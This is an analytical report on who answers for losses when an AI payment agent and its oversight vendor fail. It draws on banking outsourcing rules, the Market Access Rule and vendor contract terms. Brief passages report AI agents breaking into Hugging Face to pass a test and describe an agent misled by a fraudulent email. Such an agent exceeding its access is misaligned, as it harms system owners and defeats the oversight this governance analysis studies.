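| Default for unanswered requests | Vendor | The default let the payment through |
| Setting in use at the retailer | Retailer | Nobody changed the default |
| List of approvers | Retailer | The list still named the former manager |
| Software that applies the setting | Vendor | The software worked as designed |
| Warning when an approver's account closes | Nobody | Neither company had set one up |

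The table is most useful before the loss, because filling in the last row would force the companies to decide who should provide the warning. The retailer knows when a manager leaves, and the vendor can see that the manager has stopped answering, so each could easily assume that the other is providing it.

The table is much less useful for dividing the $1 million. The retailer has two failed components and the vendor has one, but merging two rows would change that count. The count also doesn't reflect how much each fix would have helped. A safer default would have stopped the payment whoever was on the list, which is a good reason to put more of the blame on the vendor.

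CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and companies' own policies, and advises organisations to cover both in their agreements with vendors.

### Who is accountable for an action?

In SiliconANGLE, Vellante and Case argue that dividing responsibility by layer is no longer enough. In the cloud, each company looks after its own part of the technology. But an agent's authority to act passes through a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, so Vellante and Case want "shared accountability" for the chain's decisions, actions and outcomes. Under their proposal, a company would ask which actions each party may take, which party can halt them, where to find evidence afterwards and who covers a loss.

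Vellante and Case's examples include the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had a task and were trying to pass a test, so Vellante and Case don't treat the incident as an ordinary malicious attack. They also distinguish it from cases where an agent stays within its authority but makes a bad decision.

To see their argument in a smaller case, suppose the retailer's agent may update supplier records and pay up to $10,000 without approval. A fraudulent email leads it to change a supplier's account number, and the next day it pays a genuine $9,500 invoice to the new account. The records system accepted a permitted change, and the vendor's software correctly allowed a payment under the limit. Someone has to look at both actions together to notice the theft, and a table that assigns responsibility by component may leave that job to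 no one.

The proposal's weakness is that it shares accountability. If five companies are accountable for one payment, each can blame the other four, which is the problem CoSAI's rule was meant to prevent. Vellante and Case are industry analysts, and they don't test their proposal against past failures. The retailer could still use their questions without making everyone accountable for everything. It could put one manager in charge of supplier payments from invoice to bank transfer, including any change to an account number, and give that manager a way to stop the agent, while each component keeps its own owner.

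## How do banking regulators hold banks to account for outsourced work?

Banking regulators hold a bank accountable for all of a task it outsources, even when the work passes through a chain of suppliers. In Britain, they can also fine the manager who was in charge.

These rules don't bind the retailer, so suppose its oversight vendor also sells to a bank. The bank's AI agent releases payments that business customers have ordered. The vendor provides the bank with the same service and the same $10,000 threshold. One night an approval request expires, the vendor's software lets the payment through by default, and $1 million of a customer's money goes to a stranger's account.

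### The rule they share

In June 2023, three American regulators issued joint guidance on banks' suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* requires a bank to operate safely and obey the law whether it does the work itself or pays someone else. The guidance replaced earlier documents, including one that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had used since 2013, according to the OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2023).

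The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from around the world, takes the same position in its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). The Committee says that a bank and its provider may divide the work under the cloud industry's "shared responsibility" model, but the bank's board keeps ultimate responsibility for overseeing the risk. The bank could therefore agree a detailed responsibility matrix with its oversight vendor and still have to explain the $1 million payment to its supervisor.

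The regimes differ in their legal force and in what they add to this rule:

- **United States:** the 2023 guidance follows a supplier relationship from planning to termination. It isn't binding, but regulators can act against a bank whose handling of suppliers is unsafe or breaks the law.
- **European Union:** the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding since January 2025 and covers information and communication technology (ICT). Article 28 keeps banks "fully responsible" at all times and makes them keep a register of their ICT contracts. Article 30 lists what those contracts must contain.
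- **United Kingdom:** the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, sets out its expectations in a statement called SS2/21. It expects banks to notify it before they outsource anything material.
- **Basel Committee:** its principles are guidance for large international banks and their supervisors. They cover nearly every service a bank buys, including services from its own sister companies.

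On 18 September 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published new guidelines for third-party services other than information and communication technology. They will replace its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The law firm reports that the EBA hasn't yet set a start date and plans a two-year transition for existing contracts that support critical functions.

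The split between the two EU regimes is awkward for an oversight vendor that supplies both software and people. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* counts any outside supplier of software as an ICT provider, so approval software falls under DORA. The work of people who decide which payments to approve looks more like a service under the EBA guidelines. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* criticised the 2025 draft of those guidelines because banks alone had to classify such mixed services, and almost all of the EBA's own examples were mixed. The simplest solution is probably one contract that satisfies both regimes, since both cover audits, subcontractors and exit plans.

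### Is the oversight service critical?

Whether the heavier duties apply depends on how much a bank relies on the service. The Basel Committee calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations. DORA has a similar test for a "critical or important function". The test in the American guidance also includes the effect on customers, and each bank decides which of its activities are critical.

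None of these tests depends on price. If the bank used the vendor's $60,000 service only for an agent that buys stationery, it could reasonably call the service non-critical. The same software is much more likely to be critical when it controls customers' payments.

It is harder to tell whether a service that only keeps logs is critical. If it failed, payments would continue and no customer would notice. But if the law requires the bank to show who authorised each payment, losing the logs could put the bank in breach. The service might then be critical under the legal part of the Basel test.

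Banks can also make the mistake of asking only how long they could manage without a supplier. This overlooks failures that happen without an outage. The vendor's software was running normally when it released the $1 million. DORA's test covers "defective" performance as well as interruptions, so it better suits controls that can fail by letting through what they should stop.

### What the bank needs from its vendor

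#### Audit rights

For critical functions, Article 30 of DORA requires contracts to give the bank and its supervisors unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the provider. A bank that buys oversight of its AI agents should use those rights to check which of the vendor's employees can change a timeout setting or release a payment. It should also let a test request expire to see what happens.

For a critical service, the Basel Committee wants banks to use several forms of assurance, not just a certificate, and to check how far a standard certificate matches their own requirements. A certificate may not cover the approval software, just as a PCI DSS attestation may not.

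Audits are a heavy burden on small vendors. If 50 banks each sent an auditor for two days a year, a three-person start-up would spend 100 working days hosting them. The Basel Committee accepts pooled audits, in which several banks share the work. One audit could test the software they all use, but each bank would still have to check its own settings and list of approvers.

#### Subcontractors

The Basel Committee calls the firms further down the supply chain "nth parties". For a critical service, it expects the vendor to pass on its relevant obligations to any subcontractor essential to delivering that service. The bank should also have the right to audit those firms and obtain information from them. DORA requires the contract to state whether the vendor may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions.

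Suppose the vendor sends every approval request through one messaging service. That service is essential, because nobody can approve anything if it stops. But a start-up vendor is unlikely to persuade a global messaging company to admit the bank's auditors. The bank could ask the vendor to add a second channel, such as text messages, and to refuse payments if both channels fail. These safeguards would reduce the need for an audit clause, though they wouldn't satisfy one.

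#### Exit plans

DORA requires banks to plan how they would leave a provider of critical services. SS2/21 sets the same expectation, with particular emphasis on a "stressed exit", such as one after the provider goes bankrupt. The Basel Committee's list of steps for any exit includes preserving audit trails and cancelling the provider's access to the bank's systems. Both steps matter here because the vendor holds the approval records and controls the software that releases payments.

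The bank also needs another way to approve payments. At five minutes each, checking 600 payments a day by hand would take six or seven full-time employees. A bank that bought the agent to replace those employees may no longer have them. It could keep a few trained staff and decide in advance which payments can wait. This costs less, but leaves some customers unpaid for a day or two.

### Raphaels Bank and the Christmas Eve outage

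Raphaels was a small British bank that issued prepaid and charge cards. It relied on outside firms to run its card programmes, and a subcontractor authorised the transactions. On 24 December 2015, the subcontractor's systems failed for more than eight hours. During that time, 3,367 customers couldn't use their cards, and 5,356 transactions worth £558,400 failed.

In May 2019, the PRA fined the bank £1,112,152 and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, fined it £775,100. The total of about £1.89 million was more than three times the value of the failed transactions. The PRA had already fined Raphaels about £1.28 million in 2015 over how it managed outsourcing.

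The regulators found that Raphaels had no proper process for identifying critical outsourced services or for learning how its suppliers would keep the cards working in an emergency. They didn't accuse it of causing the Christmas Eve outage, which exposed weaknesses that already existed.

The case shows why a bank needs more than a "fail closed" rule. If the oversight vendor's cloud host went down for eight hours, refusing every payment above $10,000 would prevent a theft, but it could also leave a customer unable to pay its staff. The Basel Committee expects banks to define a "tolerance for disruption", which the bank might set at two hours for this service. After that, the bank's own staff would have to take over the approvals.

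### TSB and the manager who paid a fine

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform didn't work properly, and customers had trouble using branches, telephone banking, the website and the app. TSB didn't return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation.

The platform came from SABIS, a technology company that belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB and used many subcontractors. In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million for failings that included poor management of the risks of outsourcing to SABIS. TSB still had to check whether SABIS was ready, even though the two companies shared an owner. The Basel Committee now tells banks not to assume that suppliers within their own group are less risky.

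In April 2023, the PRA also held TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, personally responsible and fined him £81,620, about one six-hundredth of TSB's own fine. It found that he hadn't ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work or got enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

#### How a duty attaches to a person

Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to hold individual executives to account. It works in three steps:

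1. The regulators approve each person who will hold one of the most senior jobs.
2. The bank gives them a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business that person answers for.
3. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can act against the manager, but they must prove that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take.

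Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. The PRA fined Abarca for breaking one that requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with regulation.

At the bank that lost $1 million, the PRA would look for the manager responsible for outsourcing or payment operations. That manager wouldn't automatically be at fault when the vendor's software failed open. The manager would have a fairly good defence if the bank had tested an expired request in January and again after each major update, and the vendor had changed the default overnight without warning. The defence would be much weaker if nobody had ever run the test and the manager had relied on the vendor's assurance that the product was safe.

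The British regime, like the card industry's advice to name one responsible person, could put the blame on someone who had no power to prevent the failure. It reduces this risk by choosing people with real authority and judging them on what they could reasonably have done, but a chief information officer may still depend on a budget that the board controls or a deadline that the parent company set. DORA instead gives ultimate responsibility for managing ICT risk to the bank's management body as a whole. This reflects how boards make decisions, but it gives individual directors less reason to ask about expired requests.

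### Supervising the suppliers directly

Holding each bank accountable separately doesn't deal well with concentration risk, the risk that arises when many banks depend on the same few suppliers. A hundred banks may each have good reasons to choose the same cloud company, but one outage there can then stop them all. Buying from several suppliers doesn't necessarily help, because if a bank's two oversight vendors both ran on Amazon's cloud, an Amazon outage could still stop both.

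#### European Union

On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first critical ICT providers under DORA. They began with the registers of contracts that banks and other financial firms keep (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*), including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*).

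Supervisors can now examine how these companies manage risk, report incidents, use subcontractors and protect their systems, according to Morgan Lewis's *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). A company that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of $36.5 billion, that would be up to $1 million a day.

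The supervisors have less power over what a provider does next. They can recommend changes, and the provider can refuse if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then order banks to suspend or stop using the service. This threat is not very believable, because a bank may need years to leave its cloud provider.

There are other doubts about how much control the EU has gained. The list covers some EU subsidiaries of American companies, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30, which is fewer than two for each company.

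#### United Kingdom

The British government, not the regulators, decides which companies are "critical third parties". Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

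The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the nine companies. They can demand information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. They can also publicly censure a provider or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but they can't fine it under this regime. They oversee only the critical services that a provider sells to the financial sector.

The three regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

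#### United States

American regulators have had a similar power since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank hires another firm for certain services, such as bookkeeping and accounting, regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Regulators don't have to designate the firm first, and they don't publish a list of the firms they examine.

This could bring a small oversight vendor under regulation much earlier than the European regimes would. Approving and recording payments is close to the clerical and accounting work that the Act covers, so a three-person start-up might come under regulators' authority with its first bank contract. Regulators would probably visit larger suppliers first. But since 2022, a related rule has required bank service providers to warn affected banks as soon as possible about a security incident that materially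 disrupts a covered service for four hours or more. A vendor new to working with banks may not know about this rule.

None of the companies on the EU or British list is a specialist in overseeing AI agents. That could change if one vendor controlled payments at hundreds of banks, because a single bad default setting or a break-in like the ones at LiteLLM could affect them all. The law sets no limit on how many companies the British government can designate, though the government expects the total to stay small.

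### Does direct supervision make banks less careful?

A bank may check a supplier less thoroughly if it knows that regulators already check it, and regulators have tried to prevent this. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the regime for critical third parties adds to the existing outsourcing rules and doesn't replace them. Designating a supplier under the regime isn't the same as authorising it, and banks must still carry out their own checks and plan for failures.

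A warning may not change how people behave. A compliance officer with 200 suppliers and too little time will concentrate on those that nobody else examines. Some providers may also see designation as a selling point. Under DORA, a company that isn't on the list can apply to join it, and few companies would volunteer for inspections and fees unless they expected customers to value the designation.

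How much harm this does depends on the supplier. An ordinary bank can't learn much about Amazon's data centres on its own, so it loses little by leaving them to regulators. But it can learn a lot about its own settings, which regulators examining Amazon wouldn't check. Inspecting Amazon's resilience, for example, would not have fixed the firewall that Capital One had misconfigured.

By contrast, European regulators are unlikely to inspect a small oversight vendor, but the bank can test most of what matters in an afternoon. The vendor may advertise that it uses a designated cloud provider, and the bank may wrongly take this as a sign that the vendor is safe too. The cloud provider can run without fault while the vendor's software approves requests that nobody has read.

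Supervisors began overseeing providers directly under DORA only in 2026, and Britain's regime started that July, so it is too early to measure whether banks have become less careful as a result. Direct supervision still seems worthwhile for the largest providers, because an individual bank has little power to make them change.

### What regulators have said about AI

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In 2025 the FCA said it didn't plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. The FCA is also one of the four regulators behind the British statements on AI agents in October and November 2026.

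In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended and take a series of steps that is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where people should intervene, recording agents' actions and restricting what agents can do. An oversight vendor can supply much of this, but FINRA's supervision rules apply to the broker.

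Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover AI agents and AI from outside suppliers. The Basel Committee's principles, published the following month, don't have separate rules for AI. The committee warns that banks may struggle to identify the risks of a new technology when their staff have little experience with it, and it expects banks to keep enough expertise in-house to monitor their suppliers. A bank that hires an oversight vendor because nobody on its staff understands AI agents would have trouble meeting that expectation.

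Regulators also worry that financial firms could come to depend on a small number of AI providers. The Bank of England warned of this in April 2025, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, raised similar concerns that October. This dependence can undermine the checks that an oversight vendor sells. If the bank's payment agent and the vendor's guardian agent use the same language model, one misleading invoice could lead both to make the same mistake.

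Early in 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical to the financial system by the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The nine companies designated so far include large cloud providers that also sell AI, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Linklaters also reports that from 2027 British financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on. Regulators could then see, before an oversight vendor fails, whether many banks are using it.

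The committee also asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. The manager responsible for the bank's payment agent can easily test one expired request, but no regulator has specified how many tests would count as reasonable steps for an agent that can behave differently each time it reads an invoice.

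## Can some controls never be handed over, and can reliance on a vendor be a defence?

Two American financial rules are more definite than a duty to take reasonable steps. Under the Market Access Rule, a stockbroker can buy software that checks orders but can't give the vendor control of it. By contrast, the rules on identifying customers allow a bank to rely on another institution's check, and the bank isn't responsible if that institution gets it wrong.

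### Orders to a stock exchange

Brokers often let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. By 2010, some brokers did not check those orders before they reached the exchange, and some accepted customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, responded with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule.

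Speed was a large part of the reason. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it could enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule therefore requires automatic checks before an electronic order reaches the exchange. They must reject orders that exceed a set credit limit, look like mistakes or break trading rules. Software that sends a bad order and then tries to cancel it doesn't qualify, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

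#### What "direct and exclusive control" means

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, but a vendor can design and host the software and carry out routine maintenance. The broker's own staff must be able to watch the checks in real time, and only they may decide to change a limit. The vendor can enter a change for them if they ask for that particular change, but not under a standing instruction. If a limit blocks a customer's orders, the broker may raise it but must record why.

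One firm asked the SEC to remove the word "exclusive" to make clear that brokers could outsource the technology. The SEC kept the word because the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order sent under its identifier. A customer that controlled the checks would also be checking its own orders, so the vendor must be independent of the customers whose orders it checks. The broker must investigate whether the product works and can't rely on the vendor's assurance alone, even if the vendor is a stock exchange.

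A large broker can never hand over the financial limits, but in one narrow exception it can let a smaller broker that sends orders through it control the check for clients trading on inside information. The smaller firm is better placed to notice such trading because the large broker may see only the smaller firm's combined trades. The large broker must first investigate thoroughly and sign a written contract that specifies the task. It must then keep reviewing the results, and it remains responsible if the smaller firm does the job badly.

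At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work. Its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC estimated that complying would take five hours of the chief executive's time a year, which is enough to ask who tested the software but too little to test it personally.

#### Knight Capital's own software

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital mistakenly sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) traced the error to Knight's order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. Knight had left an unused function in the router, and a change in 2005 had broken that function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders set off the broken function. The router could no longer register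 when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. It pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million penalty, in the first case under the Market Access Rule, was less than 3% of the loss.

Knight's case shows that exclusive control does not guarantee against failure, since the faulty code was Knight's own. Knight had no adequate check just before orders went to the market, such as one comparing them with the orders that had come in. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight's review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, when it should also have considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.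 A retailer that fills in a responsibility matrix every January could easily make the same mistake.

#### Wedbush and its customers' platforms

Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker, depended on software that other firms controlled. About 80% of the customers with direct access used trading platforms they owned or leased from outside vendors. The SEC (2014) alleged that customers could change or switch off the risk settings on these platforms, and sometimes did without Wedbush's knowledge. One customer repeatedly disabled a setting meant to prevent wash trades, in which the same trader is both buyer and seller.

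Shortly before most of the rule took effect in July 2011, Wedbush collected emails from many of the platform vendors stating that Wedbush had direct and exclusive control of the settings. The SEC alleged that this wasn't true, and that Wedbush didn't have contracts with the vendors. Vendors later used test orders to demonstrate their settings, but didn't show the actual settings for each customer. Wedbush also kept no records showing whether a setting had changed.

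The SEC (2014) announced that Wedbush admitted wrongdoing in November 2014 and agreed to pay $2.44 million. Two Wedbush officials agreed to pay more than $85,000 between them, without admitting or denying the findings.

Other brokers have made similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that used vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue alone set their financial limits. FINRA's earlier report, *Market Access*, says some firms weren't sure what their limits were.

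### When a bank may rely on another institution

American banks must verify the identity of new customers to help prevent money laundering and the funding of terrorism. A customer may already have gone through the same check at another institution, such as a broker that belongs to the same group. The regulation, 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), therefore lets the bank rely on that institution for a customer they share. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets three conditions:

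- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution has its own legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme and answers to a federal financial regulator.
- A contract requires it to certify every year that it has put that programme in place and will carry out the agreed checks.

A bank that meets all three conditions "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure, according to the 2003 explanation of the rule by the U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators. The regulation itself doesn't contain those words. Such a rule is called a safe harbour because it protects a firm from liability if the firm meets conditions set in advance. A bank that misses any of the conditions remains solely responsible.

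The safe harbour doesn't cover ordinary vendors. Suppose a car dealer arranging a loan on a bank's behalf accepts a customer's obviously forged driving licence. The bank is responsible, although it wouldn't be if it had relied on another bank's check of the licence and all the conditions held. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of a manual for American bank examiners, treats the dealer as the bank's agent and holds the bank ultimately responsible.

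Regulators' power to examine firms that work for banks doesn't change this, because it doesn't make a vendor a financial institution with its own duty to identify customers.

Even with a safe harbour, reliance on a vendor would have to be reasonable, and two cases outside this rule suggest where the limit might lie. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Order Routing Disclosure and AML Failures* describes a broker that published inaccurate reports prepared by a vendor, having kept using the vendor even after it disclosed problems with processing the data. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) describes a firm that bought its anti-money-laundering procedures from a vendor and left the generic list of warning signs unchanged, although its main business was penny stocks. The retailer would be in much the same position if it kept a vendor's default timeout without considering what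 its agent could do.

### The international version

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, also lets firms rely on each other's identity checks. Its Recommendation 17 leaves "ultimate responsibility" with the firm that relies on the check. That firm must get the identity information immediately and make sure it can obtain copies of the documents without delay, according to *Recommendation 17*, published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF. The United Arab Emirates follows this model, as its central bank (CBUAE) explains in *Reliance on a Third Party*.

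A bank in Dubai can therefore avoid repeating the work but still has to answer for a mistake, which gives it a reason to choose the other firm carefully and look at the documents. The argument for the American version is that a bank that remains responsible may repeat the whole check anyway, which saves no work. The American version also leaves somebody to answer for the mistake, because the other institution has its own regulator.

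FATF excludes outsourcing from Recommendation 17. A firm that others may rely on usually has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures, while an outsourced firm follows the hiring company's procedures under that company's control. The retailer's vendor applies the retailer's $10,000 threshold, so it is clearly outsourced. A guardian agent that makes its own judgements is harder to classify, but its vendor still has no relationship with the supplier.

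### Why are the rules so different?

Three differences between the tasks help explain the rules, and the retailer's payments can be compared on the same points:

| | Orders to an exchange | Identity checks under the safe harbour | The retailer's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator supervise the outside firm? | Sometimes | Yes | Usually not |
| How quickly can a failed check cause harm? | Within seconds | Usually more slowly | Within minutes, or seconds |
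| Who can change the check? | The broker alone | The other institution, for its own procedures | The retailer sets the rules, but the vendor can change the software |

Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because exchanges are regulated too and brokers still can't rely on an exchange's assurances. Speed probably matters more. A bank may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, and it can restrict the account in the meantime. A broker may have only minutes to act, so it needs the power to change a limit itself without waiting for a vendor.

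The retailer's agent is much closer to the broker in speed. A mistaken $1 million payment won't destabilise a market, which weakens the case for making exclusive control a legal duty for every retailer. But the money may be hard to recover, so the retailer has good reason to adopt the rule voluntarily.

### The Market Access Rule at the retailer's enforcement point

If the retailer copied the rule, only its own staff could decide to change the threshold, the timeout or the list of approvers, so the vendor couldn't switch expired requests from "reject" to "continue" in a routine update. The agent's credentials would also have to stop it from editing its own rules, or it would have the same power Wedbush's customers had.

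The retailer would also need a limit on total payments, because the rule covers a customer's combined orders as well as each order. With a limit of $100,000 a day, the software would have blocked the twelfth of the 112 payments of $9,000, after $99,000 had been paid. A hold at the bank on large payments to new accounts would be equivalent to the final check that Knight lacked.

Exclusive control would do little about the manager who approved 200 requests in a day. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports a more relevant case, in which a broker that settled with the exchange had no system for recording and reviewing traders' decisions to lift "soft blocks", which are blocks a trader can override. The retailer's $10,000 threshold is a soft block that the manager lifts with each approval, so somebody else should review a sample of the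 approvals.

The main drawback of exclusive control is that it could slow an emergency response. If the vendor noticed an attack at two in the morning, it would have to wake someone at the retailer before lowering a limit. The SEC's staff allow brokers to add outside controls that aren't under their exclusive control, provided the required ones remain in place. The retailer could similarly let the vendor stop more payments than the retailer's rules require, but never release any that those rules block. The vendor might then block some genuine invoices, but that would usually be cheaper than losing $1 million.

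### What would a reliance defence need?

The retailer could meet two of the American safe harbour's three conditions. It could test the vendor's product to make its reliance reasonable, and it could put a yearly certification in the contract. It couldn't meet the remaining condition, because no regulator supervises oversight vendors the way banking regulators supervise banks.

A legislature could create a safe harbour for agent oversight, but the vendor would first need legal duties of its own and a regulator able to penalise it. Otherwise, excusing the retailer could leave nobody accountable for a failure. The safe harbour would also need an agreed list of controls, which agent oversight still lacks, and someone competent to check the vendor's certificate. The vendor should have to renew that certificate every year and after any update that affects approvals.

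The protection should cover only what the vendor controls. A retailer that left a former manager on the list of approvers shouldn't escape a penalty because the vendor's software worked. It also shouldn't be protected if it keeps relying on a control after learning that it is faulty. A safe harbour from regulatory penalties shouldn't cancel the retailer's $1 million debt to its supplier, who had no say in choosing the vendor.

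Until those conditions exist, FATF's approach seems safer for agents that move money. The retailer could use the vendor's checks but would still be responsible for the result, and a regulator could reduce the penalty if the retailer had chosen and tested the vendor carefully. This would reward careful retailers without making a certificate a complete defence.

Reliance on the retailer's bank is a better candidate for a full defence than reliance on the vendor, because the bank already has a regulator and its own duty to know its customers. If the receiving bank had wrongly confirmed that the account belonged to the supplier, the retailer could reasonably argue that it should be excused from a regulatory penalty. The retailer would still have to check the invoice, because the confirmation would not show whether it owed the supplier $1 million.

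## Who pays under the contract and the insurance policy?

Even if a regulator excuses the retailer from a penalty, the $1 million is still missing. If the stranger has emptied the account and the bank can't get the money back, the retailer must pay its supplier out of its own funds, then try to recover the loss from the vendor or an insurer. How much it recovers depends mostly on the contract and insurance policy it signed long before the payment.

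### The terms that move the loss

Seven kinds of contract term matter here:

- **Warranty:** a promise about the product, such as that it will work as its documentation describes.
- **Disclaimer:** a statement that the vendor makes no other promises, for instance that the software is free of errors.
- **Liability cap:** a limit on how much one party can owe the other.
- **Exclusion of consequential damages:** a term that rules out indirect losses, like the one that protected Spec's.
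- **Exception to the cap:** a type of case in which the cap doesn't apply or a higher one does, often gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or a data breach.
- **Indemnity:** a promise to cover another party's losses or the claims made against it. In software contracts it usually covers only claims by outsiders.
- **Service credit:** a discount on the bill when the service falls below an agreed standard.

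A service credit is almost useless to the retailer. A credit of 10% of one month's fee would save it $500. Vendors also usually owe credits only for downtime, and this vendor's software was running when it released the payment.

A warranty that the product works as documented may not protect the retailer either. If the vendor documents "continue" as its default for unanswered requests, as HiveMQ does, the software could release the $1 million without breaching the warranty. The retailer needs a more specific promise, such as one that the software will never release a payment above the threshold without a named person's approval.

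An indemnity against outsiders' claims probably wouldn't cover the supplier's demand for $1 million, because the retailer owed that money anyway. It would be much more useful if the delivery driver sued over the broken arm.

### What vendors promise

Free tools come with the least contractual protection. LiteLLM releases its open-source gateway under the MIT licence, and HumanLayer published its approval library under the Apache 2.0 licence. Under both licences, users get the software "as is" and have no claim for a missed approval, a wrongly blocked payment or a lost log. The Apache licence makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for grossly negligent acts.

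Amazon's AWS sells guardrails for AI agents under its standard customer agreement. The agreement caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. AWS also disclaims any promise that its services will be free of errors or that customers' content won't be lost. These disclaimers cover most missed approvals, wrong blocks and missing logs. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a customer that spends $60,000 a year probably can't.

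Some security vendors promise customers more. CrowdStrike (2026), whose software protects computers from hackers, reports that it typically warrants that its cloud services will meet industry standards and work largely as documented. Customers of its managed service also get a limited warranty that covers some of the costs of a breach, and CrowdStrike is insured against claims under it. An oversight vendor could offer a similar warranty for payments released without approval. The retailer should check that it also covers the vendor's own mistakes, because a warranty against break-ins may pay nothing after a faulty update.

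Warranties seem to be rarer for AI than for other software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's law school, reports that only 17% of AI contracts include a warranty of compliance with documentation, against 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. The data came from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. An anonymous summary on stateofai.pages.dev dates the analysis to March 2025.

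The figure is only a rough guide. Mack compared "a sampling" of AI contracts with ordinary ones but doesn't say how many contracts that included. If there were 60 AI contracts, 17% would be about ten, and a few more would change the result noticeably. The sample covers AI vendors in general, so firms that sell oversight may differ. The same analysis also found that 17% of AI vendors promise to comply with all applicable laws, a separate figure that is easy to confuse with this one.

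Most vendors cap their liability, including 88% of AI vendors and 81% of ordinary software vendors. Most contracts for online software set the cap at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*.

Customers can ask for better terms. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes contracts that require the vendor to keep audit logs, or that let the customer suspend an agent even if the vendor disagrees. Others require the agent to run in "shadow mode", where it doesn't affect live decisions, until it has proved reliable. These terms could prevent a loss, but they don't require the vendor to pay if one occurs.

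### How much would the retailer recover?

The retailer's contract has the usual cap of one year's fees, so it can recover at most $60,000, or 6% of its loss. Other terms would change the result:

| Term in the contract | Most the retailer can recover | Loss it still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit of 10% of one month's fee, and nothing else | $500 | $999,500 |
| Cap of one year's fees | $60,000 | $940,000 |
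| Cap of three years' fees | $180,000 | $820,000 |
| Fixed cap of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
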